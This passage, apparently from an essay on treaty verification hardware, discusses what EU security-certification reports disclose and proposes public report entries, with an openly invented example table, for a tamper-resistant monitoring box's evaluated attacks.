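Estimators would find little of this in the documents that certification bodies publish today. Under the 2024 EU regulation, a public report must cover the product's configuration, the assumptions about its surroundings and the AVA_VAN level, but the list of required contents does not include the easiest attack or the hours spent searching for attacks. Those details belong in the laboratory's technical report, which stays confidential. A December 2025 change requires ENISA to publish each product's security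 target, including a version in English. The developer may remove trade secrets from the public version but not the threats and assumptions, so outsiders can at least check whether the evaluators treated the host state as an attacker.

A treaty could require the entries below for the monitoring box. The scores come from the host state's seven-week attack, and the hours and trial results are invented.

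| Entry | Content for the monitoring box |
|---|---|
| Cheapest attack found | Getting past the mesh and working out the signing key from the chip's power draw |
| Total and table | 19 points, sealed-box table, version 2, with samples at 0 for this attacker |
| Points for identification | Time 3, expertise 2, equipment 3, all others 0 |
| Points for exploitation | Time 4, expertise 3, equipment 4, all others 0 |
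| Search | 540 hours by three evaluators, with the developer's documents and two open samples |
| Attacks that failed | Eleven methods, with the hours spent on each |
| Traces left | A needle hole in the mesh and a seal that someone had lifted and replaced |
| Inspectors' blind trial | Found 9 of 14 opened boxes and wrongly suspected 1 of 50 untouched ones |

The last two entries go beyond what either certification scheme requires, and only they are relevant to whether anybody would notice the attack. The failed attacks show where the evaluators looked. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators spent 540 hours on the mesh or on the login page.

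The host state would read this report too. Its engineers would learn from the factor values that one expert with purchasable tools can succeed in seven weeks, which would encourage them even without the instructions. The developer should therefore fix the weakness before installation and have the laboratory search again, so that the published entry describes the easiest attack that still works. If the laboratory finds none, the first four rows stay empty, and the hours searched and the list of failed attacks become the main evidence of how strong the box is.
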